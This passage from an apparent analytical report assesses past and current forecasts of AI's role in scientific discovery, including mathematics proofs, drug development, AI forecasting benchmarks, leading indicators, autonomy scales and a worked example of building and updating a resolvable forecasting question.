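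It is also unclear which methods this question covers. Some respondents asked whether older statistical methods count as AI. Murphy and colleagues describe the question as covering drugs found with "AI methods available after 2022". If that means methods that first appeared after 2022, even rentosertib would not count, because Insilico identified its target in 2019. Almost no drug discovered with such recent methods could reach the market by 2027, since the average time from Phase I to approval is 10.5 years. If it means any method still in use after 2022, the condition excludes very little.

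The experts also expected the share of papers that mention AI methods in their abstracts to rise from about 3% in 2022 to 25% in physics and 30% in materials science and medicine by 2030. To go from 3% to 30% in eight years, the share must grow by a third every year. Stanford HAI counted about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. If the share grew by 26% a year from 3%, it would reach 19% in 2030, close to the public's forecast of about 21%.

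This is only a rough check because Stanford counted papers rather than their share of the total, and used a different database. Abstracts may also become a worse guide to AI use as AI becomes more common. One respondent predicted that scientists would stop mentioning it, just as they no longer mention using a computer. The measured share could then fall below the forecast even if almost every scientist used AI.

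A broader question from the panel's first survey is hard to answer because panel members will have to choose a single scenario for all the sciences in December 2030. On average, the experts gave a 28% chance to "slow progress" by 2030, in which AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems". AI has already progressed beyond that scenario in mathematics. They gave an average chance of 23% to "rapid progress", in which AI researchers reduce years of work to days, weeks or months and create technologies such as revolutionary materials for storing energy. The Navier–Stokes proof matches the speed described in that scenario, but laboratories have produced nothing comparable.

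### Developers' predictions

People who build AI systems know about unreleased models and can help make their own predictions come true, but they also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic. Even so, one of their most modest predictions was far too cautious about mathematics. In November 2025, OpenAI said it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 or later. In mathematics, the significant discoveries came two years early. In biology, "very small discoveries" fairly describes results such as the finding that arginine makes yeast more sensitive to caffeine.

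Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, made a bolder prediction, which many of the optimists in LEAP cited. He said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, within "a year or year and a half". He had the right problem and was only about two months too early, but OpenAI, rather than DeepMind, announced the proof. In June 2025, 15 months before that announcement, the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

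It is too early to score Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That period begins when "powerful AI" arrives, and people can disagree about whether it has. Even if the period began in 2026, it would end between 2031 and 2036. Scoring the prediction would also require an estimate of what biologists would have achieved without AI, which nobody can observe. Some statements cannot be scored at all because they are so loose that no outcome could contradict them. For example, Murphy and colleagues quote Hassabis as saying that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help.

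The Nobel Turing Challenge, proposed by the Japanese systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, is a goal rather than a forecast. It aims to build AI systems that can make Nobel-quality discoveries autonomously by 2050. King, who has helped to promote the challenge, thinks it is ahead of schedule. The 2026 proofs are good evidence for this in reasoning, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. The laboratory evidence is weaker. The main developers of AlphaFold 2 shared the 2024 chemistry prize, but for building a tool that other scientists use, and the system did not choose its own problems.

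### Can AI models forecast science?

AI models could help funders decide what to support if they could predict scientific advances. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, using CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 advances in eight disciplines. The advances became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Those that became public after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, test whether the model can predict them.

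The researchers turned each advance into up to four tasks. In the first, the model predicts whether the advance will happen by a given date, which is difficult partly because some questions describe an altered version that did not happen. In the second, it predicts which of four approaches will succeed. In the third, it designs an approach itself, and in the fourth, it predicts the month when the advance will become public.

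For example, in a result that appeared in December 2025, two compounds strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without making certain side effects worse. GPT-5.4 predicted that this would not happen by that month, chose the wrong approach from the list and gave November 2029 as the date.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Will it happen? | Which approach? | Average error in date |
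|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 9.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 12.6 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 15.7 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 25.6 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4.9 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 35.9 months late |
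| Guessing | – | 50% | 25% | – |

The models were good at recognising a promising approach but no better than chance at judging whether an advance would happen. Always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. When the models had to design an approach, their ideas were often feasible but rarely resembled what scientists did. The best of the six models, GPT-5.4, scored 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance. Letting models search for information from before their cutoff helped, but large errors remained.

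The near-chance results may not measure foresight alone. GPT-5.4 did no better on advances from before its cutoff, scoring about 50.3%, even though it might have read about them in training. The altered questions can also be more plausible than the real ones. In the painkiller example, the altered version left out several details, so GPT-5.4 reasonably judged it more likely, but the test counted this as an error. A human review of 200 advances found the great majority of questions sound, but no people answered them for comparison.

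The finding that models predict advances too late has a different weakness, because CUSP includes only advances that have already happened. Suppose 100 advances are equally likely to arrive at any time in the ten years from January 2025. The best forecast for each is the middle of the period, January 2030. By the end of 2026, about 20 have happened, on average around January 2026. Judged on those 20 alone, the forecasts would look four years too late on average. The models may still be too cautious, but CUSP cannot establish by how much.

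Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, used about 98,000 papers on AI from October 2023 to September 2025. Their benchmark has seven tasks. Five concern individual papers:

- writing the title and abstract of a future paper from the main earlier works it builds on
- predicting who will work with a given author
- predicting which earlier papers a team will build on
- predicting how many citations a paper will receive in its first year
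- predicting which earlier papers later authors will combine with it

The other two ask which topics, and which pairs of topics, will grow or shrink as a share of all papers.

On the first task, a language model rates how closely the prediction matches the real paper, from 1 to 10. The best system, a GPT-5 agent that could search earlier papers, averaged 5.86. Submitting one of the earlier works the paper builds on scored 4.31, and a paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10, so the agent closed only about 27% of the gap between those two scores. It also had a large advantage over a real forecaster, because it was told in advance which earlier works would matter. GPT-5 was also the judge and may have favoured its own style of answer.

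Ajith and colleagues also combined several of the prediction methods to generate a year's worth of imaginary papers. These were less diverse and less novel than the papers people wrote in the same period, which is consistent with the narrow range of hypotheses that Bisht and colleagues found. A funder who relied on such forecasts might favour predictable work and overlook unusual projects.

### Do the errors run one way?

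Most forecasters who were clearly wrong about mathematics expected progress to take longer than it did. They included the median LEAP expert, the Metaculus users who expected an independent solution in 2035, the president of the Clay Institute and OpenAI itself. Hassabis expected it slightly too early. Drug development has had no comparable surprise. Epoch AI's cautious forecast still holds, and the LEAP experts' forecast for 2027 may prove too optimistic.

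The comparison is partly unfair for the same reason as CUSP's dates. A forecast that was too slow is proved wrong as soon as the event happens, but one that was too fast is proved wrong only when its deadline passes. Scoring long-range forecasts after one year will therefore mostly find those that were too slow. This objection applies less to the LEAP question, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose it before the proofs and asked it of the same experts as the drug question. But it is only one question, and the drug forecasts have not yet reached their first deadline.

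We also have good reason to expect larger surprises where answers are easy to check. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 9.5% with 1,000 attempts and 63% with 10,000. If software can reliably identify a correct attempt, ten times as much computing makes an unlikely result probable, even if the model doesn't improve. The gain is smaller in practice because agents often make the same mistakes, but better models also raise the chance of success on each attempt. A forecast based on how often human mathematicians solved such problems accounts for neither the extra attempts nor the better models.

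Extra candidates help laboratory work much less than they help mathematics and algorithm design, because a laboratory can test only a few of them. Forecasters should therefore allow for sudden jumps in those two fields. For drugs, the trials already under way are a better guide to the next few years, though a large increase in testing capacity or a reliable substitute for slow trials could make forecasts based on them too slow as well.

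## Measures that would track the contribution of AI

Many forecasts about AI in science concern results that are years away, such as AI's share of drug revenue in 2040. To revise them sensibly before then, forecasters need leading indicators, which are measures that change before the outcome does. One indicator is unlikely to be enough. For example, computers have kept improving in ways that the number of transistors per chip does not capture, as Henry Kressel points out in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*. A useful set would cover the inputs to research, the process, its outputs and the eventual outcomes for society.

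### Inputs and process

Inputs are the resources laboratories put into AI-assisted research, and process indicators measure how much of the work machines do. The lags in the table are rough estimates.

| Indicator | Data source | Usual lag | How someone could inflate it | Collected now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI tools and automated laboratories | Budgets, grant records | About a year | Relabel ordinary software as AI | In part, with varying definitions |
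| Computing used for research, in processor-hours | Data-centre and cloud bills | Weeks | Run wasteful searches | By operators, rarely in public |
| Robot-run experiments that yield usable data | Laboratory software | Days | Split one experiment into many | By individual laboratories |
| Share of tested hypotheses that a machine proposed | Project registers, author statements | Months | Have the AI restate a scientist's idea | Not regularly |
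| Share of experiments that a machine chose | Laboratory software | Days | Let software reorder a list that people wrote | By some self-driving laboratories |
| Human decisions per experimental cycle | Logs of decisions | Days | Bundle many decisions into one approval | Rarely |

Inputs, such as computing, are the easiest measures to count but the least informative. Computing per project may fall because methods have improved, as when weight sharing cut the computation needed for architecture search by a factor of hundreds or more. Any rate based on hypotheses should include only tested ones in its denominator, since a language model can write thousands overnight.

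*Autonomous Research Agents* found that 21 of 24 systems disclosed at least one point where people step in. Counting these points gives them all equal weight, but as King notes, replacing a reagent bottle is not equivalent to supplying the decisive idea. A useful log would separately record who chose the problem, proposed the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, fixed failures and interpreted the result.

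Journals already collect part of this information for human authors. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, used statements from 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers in which authors list who performed each of 14 standard roles. By 2025, the share of a team's members credited with ideas or methods was 2.6 percentage points lower than in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The statements do not record AI use, so they cannot be used to determine whether AI caused the change.

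Bianchini and Coroama propose adding an AI score for each role, from 0 for no involvement to 5 for largely autonomous work. They gave their own paper a 2 for conceptualisation, a 3 for formal analysis and a 0 for supervision. The scheme would take little effort to adopt, but co-authors already negotiate over credit, and two teams could easily score the same help differently.

Governments could also require such figures from the projects they fund. In November 2025, the United States launched the Genesis Mission by executive order to build a national AI platform for science around the Department of Energy's laboratories. According to the government-technology news site MeriTalk, annual reports must cover the platform's status, user engagement, research outcomes and partnerships. Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* notes that the order sets no quantitative scientific targets and does not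 define meaningful acceleration. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* recommends having fewer priority areas than the current 26, with quantifiable measures of success.

### Outputs and outcomes

The later layers are closer to what society wants from science, but they take longer to measure.

| Indicator | Data source | Usual lag | How someone could inflate it | Collected now? |
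|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted findings that an independent laboratory has replicated | Replication studies | 1–5 years | Choose easy findings or a friendly laboratory | Not regularly |
| Cost per confirmed finding | Project accounts | 1–5 years | Leave out failures and staff time | Rarely |
| Time from question to independent confirmation | Project logs | 1–5 years | Start the clock late or drop unfinished projects | Rarely |
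| Approved drugs with an AI-chosen target or AI-designed molecule | Regulators, company disclosures | About 10 years | Apply the AI label loosely | In part, by several trackers |
| AI-proposed materials in products on sale | Patents, product data | Years to decades | Count prototypes as products | Not regularly |

Counting failed projects can greatly increase the measured cost per confirmed finding. If a laboratory spends $10 million on 50 equally expensive projects and confirms five findings, each finding costs $2 million. Leaving out 40 of the failed projects would reduce the apparent cost to $400,000.

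Scripps AI Enablement's *The autonomous AI scientist landscape*, the best available list of systems, records the strongest kind of evidence for each of 65 systems but does not yet track replication. For 22 systems, that evidence is work in a physical laboratory, while 39 have only benchmark results. The laboratory category includes systems that operated equipment without confirming a new hypothesis. Stanford HAI found that experiments had confirmed results from only a handful of multi-agent systems.

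Replication also needs a precise definition. King calls a result repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again under the same conditions, and reproducible if it survives a relevant change, such as a different laboratory or instrument. When the robot Eve tested claims from research on breast cancer cells, it found significant evidence of repeatability for 43 statements, but evidence of reproducibility or robustness for only 22. A count of "replicated findings" could therefore almost double if repeatability were enough to qualify.

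Outcomes should be compared with their historical trend. According to Jack Scannell's chapter in the OECD volume, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, DNA sequencing and other research tools became far cheaper or more widely used. Scannell suggests one reason for the decline is the growing stock of cheap, effective older drugs, which new drugs have to beat. Approvals per dollar could therefore stay flat even if AI were helping substantially.

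Interviews can provide some of the information these counts miss. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Charting AI’s Role in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an interview study on where scientists find AI useful in their field and where they don't. A report is due in late 2026.

### What would have happened without the AI

These indicators describe what happened but don't show how much of it would have happened without AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system's performance from the effect of how people and AI work together, and treats the quality of the evidence for either as a further question. Researchers can estimate AI's contribution in several ways, each with a serious weakness.

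Randomly choosing which projects use AI is the most reliable way to measure its average effect, though such trials are slow and expensive. King cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. A trial should therefore also include projects that AI handles alone, wherever this is safe and practical. Even a good trial cannot establish whether a particular discovery depended on AI, because it estimates only an average effect.

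When the search space is defined, researchers can measure the AI's contribution by repeating the search without it. Suppose the AI needs 40 experiments to reach a target, ordinary Bayesian optimisation needs 50 and random choice needs 240. The acceleration factor is 6 against random choice but only 1.25 against Bayesian optimisation software that the laboratory could already use. This method does not suit open questions, where nobody can list the candidates. An expert who already knows the answer also cannot repeat the search fairly.

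A version that needs fewer resources changes the data instead of removing the AI. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked which cell type a gene is most active in. If researchers edit the data so that a different cell type is correct, the agent should change its answer. If they remove the relevant evidence, it should decline to answer, and if they make an irrelevant change, it should give the same answer. This tests whether the answer came from the data, which can't be determined from a single run, but not whether a scientist would have reached the same answer.

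Researchers can also have the AI and a group of specialists record their predictions before an experiment. If the AI gives a hypothesis a 60% chance, the specialists give it 10% and it turns out to be right, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.81. Consistently lower scores for the AI would suggest it had knowledge the specialists lacked. King considers such tests on unsolved problems the strongest evidence, provided researchers also record the system's configuration and any human contributions in advance. A developer could still register hundreds of predictions and publicise only the successes, so whoever runs the register must publish them all. Even then, somebody might have run the same experiment without the AI's prediction.

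Machine-readable logs can show who decided what, and when. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends recording the model's version, instructions and settings, and naming a person responsible for checking each AI contribution. A log may prove that an AI suggested a target first, but it can't prove that a scientist wouldn't have found it soon afterwards. Logs also omit conversations held outside the system. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests using such logs to pay contributors automatically, which would give people a financial reason to exaggerate their own part or their system's.

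The time until somebody else finds the same result also helps show how much sooner a discovery came. If an independent group finds it eight months later, the first group brought the discovery forward by about eight months. A second Navier–Stokes proof followed about ten weeks after OpenAI's, but AI did much of that work too, so the gap is a poor guide to how long people would have needed without AI. For most discoveries, nobody can observe this gap because other groups stop looking once the result is public.

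Logs and registered predictions take little enough work to use for every project. A funder could also use random assignment in a small share of projects, which would help show how far the logs and predictions can be trusted.

### Autonomy scales

King's autonomy scale is one of several, and a system's level depends heavily on which scale is used. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which proposes a scale for large shared research facilities, puts the A-Lab at the top of that scale and describes it as independent of human supervision. This overstates the A-Lab's autonomy, because people chose its targets and a graduate student has to intervene when its robots fail at night.

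Other scales would place the A-Lab lower. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) grades laboratories by what they can do and whether people have to intervene. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) also grades by who has the authority to accept a result. In the table, only the last placement comes from the scale's developers, and the others follow from the published definitions.

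| Scale | Top level | Level that fits the A-Lab | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoResearch AI* | 4 | 2 | People verify the results |
| King | 5 | 3 | The loop runs on a question that people set |
| *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* | 5 | 3 or 4 | The loop is closed, but people resolve some failures |
| *Autonomous Research Agents* | 4 | 4 | Results affect the next step |
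| *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* | 5 | 5 | The developers consider it fully autonomous |

A question such as "Will there be a Level 4 AI scientist by 2030?" is therefore useless unless it names the scale. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) offers a more practical measure, the outermost feedback loop that a system can reliably complete without a mandatory human step. The loop may involve only computing, extend to physical experiments, or include deciding what to study. The A-Lab comes close to completing the physical loop, but it does not choose its own research goals.

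A high level of autonomy does not make a discovery important. Adam worked largely by itself but made modest discoveries, while the far more important proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed months of human guidance. King recommends reporting autonomy separately from capability, reliability, scientific significance and risk, and basing the autonomy level on observed interventions rather than marketing claims.

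More autonomy is not always desirable. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* recommends aiming for Levels 3 and 4 at large shared facilities, where failed experiments are expensive and users' needs vary. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a mathematical model in which scientific knowledge grows most with a mixture of human and AI work. The model assumes that AI raises output but also causes different studies to share errors and suppresses null results (experiments that find no effect). The conclusion depends on these assumptions, which are plausible but need testing in real laboratories.

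### Writing a question that can be settled

Indicators help forecasters only if they bear on a clear question. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 suggested research questions and 12 later rated them from 1 to 5. The experts gave the highest importance rating, 4.62, to the question of how to validate forecasts. They rated the question of how effective long-term forecasting can be at 4.1 for importance but only 2.13 for feasibility. Each average comes from about eight or nine people, so small differences between them mean little.

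Gruetzemacher and colleagues also adopt four criteria from the researcher Allan Dafoe. A good forecasting target should be well defined, possible to judge objectively, reasonably likely to happen in the near term, and informative about progress in a way that helps people make decisions.

Here is a question designed with these criteria in mind: "Take the first eligible AI-proposed drug target for liver fibrosis that researchers enter in a named public register during 2027. Will an independent laboratory replicate the predicted effect by 31 December 2029?" A "yes" requires all of the following:

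- **Proposal:** A dated log shows that the AI named the target and predicted the effect before any person did. Two outside specialists find no earlier publication proposing it. People may choose the disease.
- **Testing:** After registration, a first laboratory blocks the target in human liver organoids and includes untreated organoids for comparison.
- **Confirmation:** The treated organoids contain at least 30% less collagen, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, and at least 90% of the cells survive.
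- **Replication:** A second laboratory meets the same threshold. It shares no authors, cell batches or funding from the AI's developer with the first.

The question resolves as "no" if nobody registers an eligible target in 2027 or if the second result is not public by the deadline. Three liver researchers, named in advance, decide disputed cases by majority vote. These rules avoid a problem with LEAP's Millennium question, whose answer depends partly on when an institute chooses to make a statement.

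### Multiplying the steps

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend breaking uncertain targets into parts. Here each step can happen only if the previous one has, so the forecaster needs conditional probabilities, the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. These are invented for illustration:

| Step | Chance if earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Researchers register an eligible target | 90% |
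| A first laboratory tests it in time | 70% |
| The test confirms the effect | 20% |
| A second laboratory tests it in time (50%) and confirms the effect (65%) | 32.5% |

The forecast is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.325, or about 4.1%.

The chances of confirmation and replication come from a simple model in which 20 of every 100 proposed targets are correct, and a laboratory confirms 80% of correct targets and 5% of incorrect ones. The first laboratory confirms 16 correct targets and 4 incorrect ones, or 20% of the 100. A second laboratory with the same error rates confirms about 13 of those 20, or 65%.

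### Updating when an indicator moves

Suppose the 20% confirmation rate came from 50 earlier tests, of which 10 succeeded. Over the next six months, laboratories test 20 more AI-proposed targets and confirm 10. The forecaster should combine the results, which gives 20 out of 70, or 29%, rather than replace the old rate with the new 50%. If a much better AI model proposed the recent targets, the forecaster could reasonably give the older tests less weight.

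The effect on the final forecast depends on why the rate rose. If the AI is proposing more correct targets, a confirmed target is also more likely to replicate. The second laboratory's success rate rises from 65% to 71%, and the forecast rises from 4.1% to 6.4%. But if the first laboratories have become less strict and are confirming more incorrect targets, a strict second laboratory's success rate falls to 47%, and the forecast stays almost unchanged at 4.2%.

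The forecaster therefore also needs to watch the replication rate. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend following several imperfect indicators and deciding in advance which changes should trigger a reassessment. One trigger here might be a confirmation rate above 30% for two consecutive half-years.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend asking how a forecast would change under different decisions. If a funder promised to pay for replications and this raised the chance of a timely second test from 50% to 90%, the forecast would rise from 4.1% to 7.4%. Guaranteeing that researchers register an eligible target would raise it only to 4.6%. In this example, paying for replication helps much more than generating more proposals, though better proposals would also help.

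### When the steps depend on each other

Targets that pass a test in one laboratory are much more likely than average to pass in a second, because the first laboratory has already removed most of the incorrect ones. A common mistake is to multiply overall success rates as if the steps were independent. Only 20% of all targets pass a laboratory test, and using 20% for the second laboratory as well would give a forecast of 1.3%, less than a third of the correct figure.

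Dependence can also make a "yes" less meaningful. Suppose both laboratories use the same faulty dye, so that every incorrect target that passes the first test also passes the second. The second laboratory then confirms 84% of the targets it tests instead of 65%, and the forecast rises to 5.3%. But the chance that a target with two positive results is correct falls from 98% to 76%. King gives a similar warning about laboratories that use identical software and equipment. The resolution criteria could reduce this risk by requiring the second laboratory to measure collagen by a different method.

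### Does the question meet the criteria?

The question is well defined, three named people can settle disputes, and the answer would help a funder decide how much to spend on AI proposals and replications. Its weakness is that a "yes" is unlikely in the near term. With a forecast of 4.1%, almost everyone would expect a "no", so a single result would help little in judging who forecasts well.

Asking whether any AI-proposed target will replicate would make "yes" more likely, but the answer would mostly reflect the number of attempts. With 50 registered targets and independent results, the chance of at least one success would be about 90%. It would be better to ask how many of the first 50 will replicate, which would be about two on average under these assumptions. Forecasters could also predict how many of these targets the first laboratories will test by the end of 2028, and get feedback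 a year earlier.

### Which measures from architecture search carry over

Some NAS measures are useful in laboratory science, and others work only when evaluation is cheap and the score matches the goal.

| Measure in NAS | Use in laboratory science |
|---|---|
| Gain over random search with the same candidates and budget | Carries over where people can list the candidates |
| Agreement between a cheap score and a full evaluation | Carries over, with replicated results as the full evaluation |
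| Variation between repeated runs | Carries over, but laboratories must also vary staff, equipment and materials |
| Computing used, in GPU-days | Carries over only in part, because staff and experiments cost money too |
| Best score on a public benchmark | Rarely carries over, because most laboratory scores are proxies |
| Number of candidates tested | Measures effort, not discovery |

Agreement between approximate and full evaluations deserves more attention than it gets. Yu and colleagues used Kendall's tau to show that weight sharing ranked architectures almost at random. Biologists could use the same statistic to compare an AI system's ranking of hypotheses with the sizes of the effects that laboratories later find. They would have to test some low-ranked hypotheses as well as high-ranked ones, as the halicin researchers did with molecules, because otherwise nobody could tell whether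 the ranking was any good. This would use part of the budget on experiments that will probably fail.
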